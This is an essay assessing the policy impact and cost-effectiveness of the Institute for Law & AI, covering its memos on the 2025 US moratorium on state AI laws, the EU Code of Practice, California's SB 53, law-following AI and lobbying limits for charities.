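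His best evidence is that companies don't use the safety measures they already know about. SaferAI rated Anthropic highest, at 35 per cent, but a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59 per cent. Political pressure might close that 24-point gap without new research. The remaining 41 points would require measures that no company was using, and some of those may need new technical work or new rules.

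Segerie's evidence about awareness is weaker. He found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. A reader who searched by meaning found that 108, or 7 per cent, mentioned losing control of AI or something similar. Segerie replied that fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or permanent disempowerment. That is a fair distinction, but an official who worries about losing control of AI may support many of the same laws.

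Persuasion also takes more work than a count of meetings suggests. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. But he credits one campaigner in Canada with organising a cross-party group of members of parliament and triggering hearings on superintelligence. Although a hearing is still some way short of a law, few legal memos are likely to have produced such a visible result from one person's work.

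Segerie makes an exception for research that turns political will into requirements, such as working out what the European AI Office should ask of companies and making limits on dangerous AI consistent between countries. LawAI's lawyers do similar work. He also admits that groups known for advocacy can lose access to technical and diplomatic meetings, so a field whose researchers all became campaigners would lose some of its influence.

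Lawyers can move into advocacy much more easily than into machine learning, so for them advocacy is probably the more serious alternative to legal research. In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, Radzaj (2026), a barrister, wants more of his profession to help build political will. Donors can fund legal research, technical alignment or advocacy.

### What American charities may spend on lobbying

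American tax law makes it harder for donors to switch from research to lobbying. Section 501(c)(3) charities can receive tax-deductible gifts, but they may not support candidates and may do only limited lobbying. Many choose a formula that bases the limit on their spending. Under that formula, a charity that spent $5.1 million a year, as LawAI did in 2025, could spend up to $405,000 on lobbying, or about 8 per cent of the total. It could use no more than a quarter of that $405,000 to urge the public to contact legislators.

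The same law leaves a lot of room for legal research. Nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and does not directly urge readers to contact legislators. Technical advice that a congressional committee has requested in writing doesn't count either. A charity can therefore pay lawyers all year to explain what is wrong with a bill, but it would soon reach its lobbying limit if it paid them to ask legislators for their votes.

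Section 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without a fixed limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. For a donor with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to a charity costs about $659,000 after federal tax. Giving $659,000 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same, so each dollar would have to do about one and a half times as much good there to match the charity. That may be easy to achieve, because so few safety groups lobby. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

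### Lawyers in earlier movements

Scholars of social movements have long argued over how much lawyers achieve without political support. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts rarely bring about major social change alone. The Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional in 1954, but ten years later only about one per cent of black children in the South went to school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act, which let federal officials withhold money from segregated schools, and by 1973 the share was more than 90 per cent.

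Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) is more favourable to lawyers. McCann studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women, and found that unions used lawsuits to recruit members and pressure employers, even when they did not win in court. In Washington State a union lost on appeal in 1985, but the state still agreed to a settlement that raised pay.

Both books are mainly about litigation, whereas LawAI mostly writes for legislators and regulators. But a memo has even less force than a judgment if nobody with power wants to use it. McCann's unions already had members and organisers who could use a legal argument. AI safety has few of either, which supports Green-Lowe's view of what is missing. The shortage also suggests that lawyers would do more good working closely with campaigns than writing for other academics.

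### What happened when political will rose

In 2026 the American government became much more willing to act on AI. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but it expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Even so, on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system that left many questions open.

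In this episode, officials who wanted to stop a release used an existing power instead of waiting for Congress to pass an AI statute, which seems to favour the advocates. But they had that power only because Congress had already given the department broad authority over exports, which is the sort of preparation LawAI recommends. A law written for the purpose could also have set out what Anthropic had to prove to get its models back, and given it a way to appeal.

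It is also unclear whether advocates created the political will. Segerie concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's subsequent meeting with the White House may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all civil society organisations combined. He still thinks advocates have to prepare officials before an alarming event happens, because it will lead to regulation only if people in power understand what it means and know what to do next.

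By December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

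Good drafting becomes more valuable as political will rises, because improvements to a bill matter only if it passes. Suppose a lawyer could make one of these bills a fifth more effective. If the bill has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the improvement is worth 1 per cent of the good the original bill would do as law. At a 40 per cent chance, it is worth 8 per cent. A campaign that raised the chance of passage by two percentage points would be worth 2 per cent in both cases, so it would do more good than the lawyer's work if the bill had a 5 per cent chance, but less if it had a 40 per cent chance.

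The lawyer's advantage disappears if someone else would have made the same improvement, and a bill that looks likely to pass attracts advice from companies, universities and other research groups. Political will therefore increases both the value and the supply of legal work, so a donor who waits until a bill is popular may pay for advice that the bill's sponsors could have got elsewhere.

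## What legal research has achieved so far

In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that American law should protect a right to privacy. New York's highest court rejected the idea in 1902, but the state legislature passed a privacy statute the next year, and Georgia's Supreme Court recognised the right in 1905. Reinstein and Dylan R. (2024), in *Legal scholarship*, give the article as an example of high-impact legal research and say that courts have cited it in major decisions such as *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court held that states could not ban married couples from using contraception.

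*Griswold* is a poor example of legal research shaping the law, because Hugo Black, the justice who cited Warren and Brandeis's article on privacy, was dissenting. He complained that the majority was turning a phrase from an article about private lawsuits into a constitutional rule. But he also credited Warren and Brandeis with the state statutes and court rulings that let people sue over privacy, so their influence there is hard to dispute. The first statute came 13 years after the article, which is a long time if transformative AI is coming soon.

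Few articles have a comparable effect. In *The Web of Law*, Thomas Smith found that 43 per cent of the law review articles he studied had no citations, and nearly 80 per cent had ten or fewer. Chief Justice John Roberts joked in 2011 that the typical article concerned Kant's influence on the law of evidence in 18th-century Bulgaria. But Lee Petherbridge and David Schwartz found that the Supreme Court had used legal scholarship in about a third of its decisions over six decades, and more often in important or difficult cases. Still, a citation doesn't show that an article changed the result, because judges sometimes reach a conclusion first and look for support afterwards.

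It is also hard to tell in advance which research is good. Reinstein and Dylan R. point out that students run the top American law journals and choose most of the articles, sometimes after reading only the abstract. Authors can submit to 50 or 100 journals at once. Publication in a well-known law review is therefore weaker evidence of quality than publication in a good scientific journal.

Reinstein runs The Unjournal, which pays experts to publicly evaluate research, and he has considered extending it to law. He and Dylan R. had an informed suspicion that high-impact scholarship might be found in places such as LawAI's research and Gabriel Weil's work on damages for near misses, though they expected such impact to be hard to predict. By June 2026 The Unjournal had built a prototype tool for finding and rating legal research but had not started a pilot, because it lacked a senior legal scholar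 to help lead one.

LawAI now writes mainly for officials, so its own record is a better guide to its value than the record of the average law review article. Judging that value requires knowing whether LawAI produced useful work, whether the work changed a decision, and whether the decision made a catastrophe less likely. LawAI's output is well documented, but the evidence that it changed decisions is patchy and comes mostly from its own annual report, and nobody has measured the effect on risk.

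### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of such bills, and an official called the parliamentarian advises on which provisions comply. To satisfy the rule, Senator Ted Cruz tied this moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. The parliamentarian cleared his version, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025).

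In *The AI Moratorium*, LawAI lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued that the text went further than Cruz said. A new clause let the Commerce Department take back broadband grants from states that broke the moratorium. The clause did not distinguish the new $500 million from the $42.45 billion already promised to states, so a state that accepted a small new grant could lose a much larger old one. They also thought companies themselves could probably sue to enforce the moratorium.

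Others were already attacking the provision on similar grounds. Before the parliamentarian's first ruling, 27 House Democrats had written that it "plainly violates the Byrd rule", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Don't Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium*. On the evening of 25 June, the parliamentarian raised concerns with Cruz and with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. LawAI drafted its memo on the Byrd Rule, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, the next day. In it, Arnold and Bullock (2025) acknowledged that the parliamentarian might already have found the funding problem.

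On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the moratorium could stay under the Byrd Rule if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The Democrats' announcement of her ruling did not mention LawAI's other objection, which concerned private lawsuits. Arnold and Bullock thought the 30 June text still had both problems.

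LawAI's next memo came closer to the decisive moment. On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to preserve child safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The moratorium would last five years and exempt such laws, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* that the exemption would probably not protect these laws. A law like the ELVIS Act burdens AI companies almost exclusively, so it would not meet the condition.

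Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that she backed out after groups seized on a loophole that would have cost Tennessee its protections for children and artists. This is the best evidence that a legal argument mattered, but Axios did not name LawAI, and Blackburn would almost certainly have heard about the flaw without it. Cantwell made much the same argument about child safety laws in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Her office collected statements from opponents, including a coalition of more than 130 organisations that objected to the same phrase and an advocacy group that singled out the ELVIS Act.

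Most reporters who reconstructed the vote credited politics. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributed it to Republicans who distrusted large technology companies, and did not mention the Byrd Rule. In Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Republican staffers and lobbyists gave all the credit to the podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis, who spent a day urging listeners to call their senators and pressing the White House to keep President Trump out of the fight. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

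LawAI's work did reach conservatives. On 26 June, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, quoted its analysis of the broadband clause in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*. They used the analysis to argue that small conservative states needed the broadband money, whereas California and New York could afford to refuse it and keep their AI laws.

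Although the final vote against the moratorium was 99 to 1, Nguyen reports that the Senate was unofficially deadlocked at 50–50 until Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, joined the moratorium's opponents. Neil Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, described the near-unanimous vote as a way for Republican leaders to reunite their party, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. When one senator can decide the outcome, even a small contribution may matter. LawAI's memos may have helped, but the reporting gives no reason to think the moratorium would have passed without them.

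### The executive order

The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. LawAI's Charlie Bullock criticised a leaked draft of an executive order on 20 November 2025, and Trump signed the order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) found the signed order's substance "virtually identical" to the draft's.

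The White House had removed from the draft an attack on SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, and a dismissive remark about catastrophic risk. Bullock called this a minor win for people worried about AI safety. He did not claim to have caused it, and the draft had many other critics.

Bullock's legal predictions are better evidence of the quality of LawAI's work. He thought courts would probably reject claims that state AI laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce, because in 2023 the Supreme Court had generally limited such claims to laws that discriminate against businesses from other states. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging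 Colorado AI Act*, xAI also made the interstate commerce claim, but the government did not. The government's lawyers may have shared Bullock's doubts, although they could have had other reasons for leaving the claim out.

State legislators have mostly continued to pursue AI regulation, and they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. The same report found no sign that the White House had challenged a state law in court or withheld money, presumably because it did not count joining xAI's suit. Bullock's analysis could have reassured legislators, but the sponsor of an Illinois AI bill said she ignored the threat because her state was "pretty independent". The threat remains, as the Justice Department created a task force on AI in November that absorbed the unit responsible for suing states, according to Stanciuc's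 *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (2026).

### The European code of practice

LawAI's most direct access to policymakers was in Brussels. Winter held a legal advisory role at the European AI Office while the office prepared the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter sets out how developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

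An advisory role is better evidence of influence than a memo that officials may never have read. But 13 independent experts led the drafting, more than 1,000 people and organisations contributed, and the European Commission has its own lawyers. The AI Act already called for a code, so Europe would probably have had one without Winter. His counterfactual impact is the difference his advice made to the text. That might be a clause that survives a court challenge or very little, and only the people who worked on the drafts can judge.

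Whether the code reduces risk depends on what companies do differently because of it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge enforcement. Under another recent EU law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission fined Apple and Meta 13 months after opening investigations into them. The possibility of a fine may still influence companies before any is imposed, and the code applies to most of the companies whose models could plausibly cause a catastrophe. For someone concerned with existential risk, this makes the code the most promising item in LawAI's record.

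LawAI and the University of Cambridge have also begun publishing a legal commentary on these rules. If regulators or courts come to rely on it, their citations will make its influence easier to trace than that of private advice.

### California's report and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June. In April, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025) recommended that California treat insurance as a supplement to liability, not a replacement for it. The comments also warned against safe harbours, which protect companies from lawsuits if they follow certain rules. LawAI also commented on which developers the state's rules should cover and on protection for whistleblowers.

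LawAI says in its annual report that it recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the final text. This doesn't establish whether LawAI changed the text a great deal or not at all. The March draft already contained the main recommendations of the June version: greater transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

The expert group itself clearly influenced legislation. Scott Wiener, a state senator, expanded his bill SB 53 in July to follow its recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. LawAI had wanted no safe harbour from ordinary liability, and the law contains none, but a law that mostly requires disclosure has little need for one. Wiener had put whistleblower protections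 in the bill in February, before LawAI sent its comments.

Bullock describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires safety protocols like those every leading developer already publishes. It may still stop companies from dropping those protocols when they become inconvenient, and other states can build on it. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would also require independent audits.

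SB 53's weakness also makes the defeat of the moratorium less valuable. If Cochrane and Fitzhenry were right, California could have refused the broadband money and kept its AI laws, but Cantwell argued that the commerce secretary could force states to accept the deal. Either way, someone concerned with extinction should value the defeat mainly for the stronger state laws it left possible.

### Law-following AI

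LawAI says it has begun to "catalyze a field" of research on law-following AI, and some evidence from academics supports this. LawAI held a workshop at Cambridge in August 2025 and planned another for June 2026. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, said he left the first with ideas for papers and collaborations. The 2026 paper on legal alignment by Noam Kolt and others is further evidence of interest, although Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI co-wrote it.

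Winter's appearance before the European Parliament let legislators hear the proposal, but that is far from adopting it. OpenAI instructed its models to comply with applicable laws in its first Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. It published the document in May 2024, a year before O'Keefe and his colleagues released the full proposal. O'Keefe had been writing about the idea since at least 2022 and had worked at OpenAI, so he might have had some influence there. But a company can change its own rules at any time. Law-following AI will have little effect on policy until a legislature or a government purchasing office requires it.

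### Former fellows and scholars

Two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more scholars and a former summer fellow were due to join in 2026. Other alumni work at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the UK AI Security Institute. These jobs are easier to verify than influence on a bill, and an official can affect many decisions over several years.

However, the fellowships attract people who already have good prospects. One of the three former fellows featured in LawAI's annual report had clerked for two federal judges and worked in the State Department's legal office before her fellowship. She and one of the others now work at LawAI, so their fellowships served partly as recruitment. The third, Henry Thompson, is the economist who modelled how sanctions might restrain a misaligned superintelligence, and he did research on that subject during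 his fellowship.

If time at LawAI raised each of the five AI Office recruits' chances of working at the office by 20 percentage points, LawAI added one official in expectation. The gain is how much better that official is than the person the office would otherwise have hired. It could be large if the other candidate knew little about catastrophic risk, and small if the office had several good lawyers to choose from.

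### Results for $5.1 million

LawAI produced more than 30 publications in 2025 and spent $5.1 million, which is less than $170,000 per publication. The publications themselves cost less than that, because the money also paid for advice, fellowships and three large events. A publication's cost does not show how much influence it had.

A better measure is the cost of changing a decision. Suppose LawAI spent a tenth of its budget, $510,000, on the moratorium and made the moratorium's defeat one percentage point more likely. That is equivalent to paying $51 million for a certain defeat. For comparison, Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that technology companies and investors pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political groups that would target politicians sceptical of AI. If the memos raised the chance of defeat by only a tenth of a percentage point, the equivalent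 price rises to $510 million. The reporting on the vote is consistent with either effect, and with no effect.

The Founders Pledge recommendation and the large grants show that outsiders had confidence in LawAI, but they do not show what its work changed.

A funder could find out more for a small fraction of LawAI's annual budget. It could pay an independent lawyer to compare drafts of the European code before and after Winter's advice, and ask the officials why they made each change. It could ask congressional staff what they knew about the broadband clause before they read LawAI's analysis, and ask the AI Office whom it would have hired instead of LawAI's alumni. The interviews would be most useful soon, while people still remember who suggested what.
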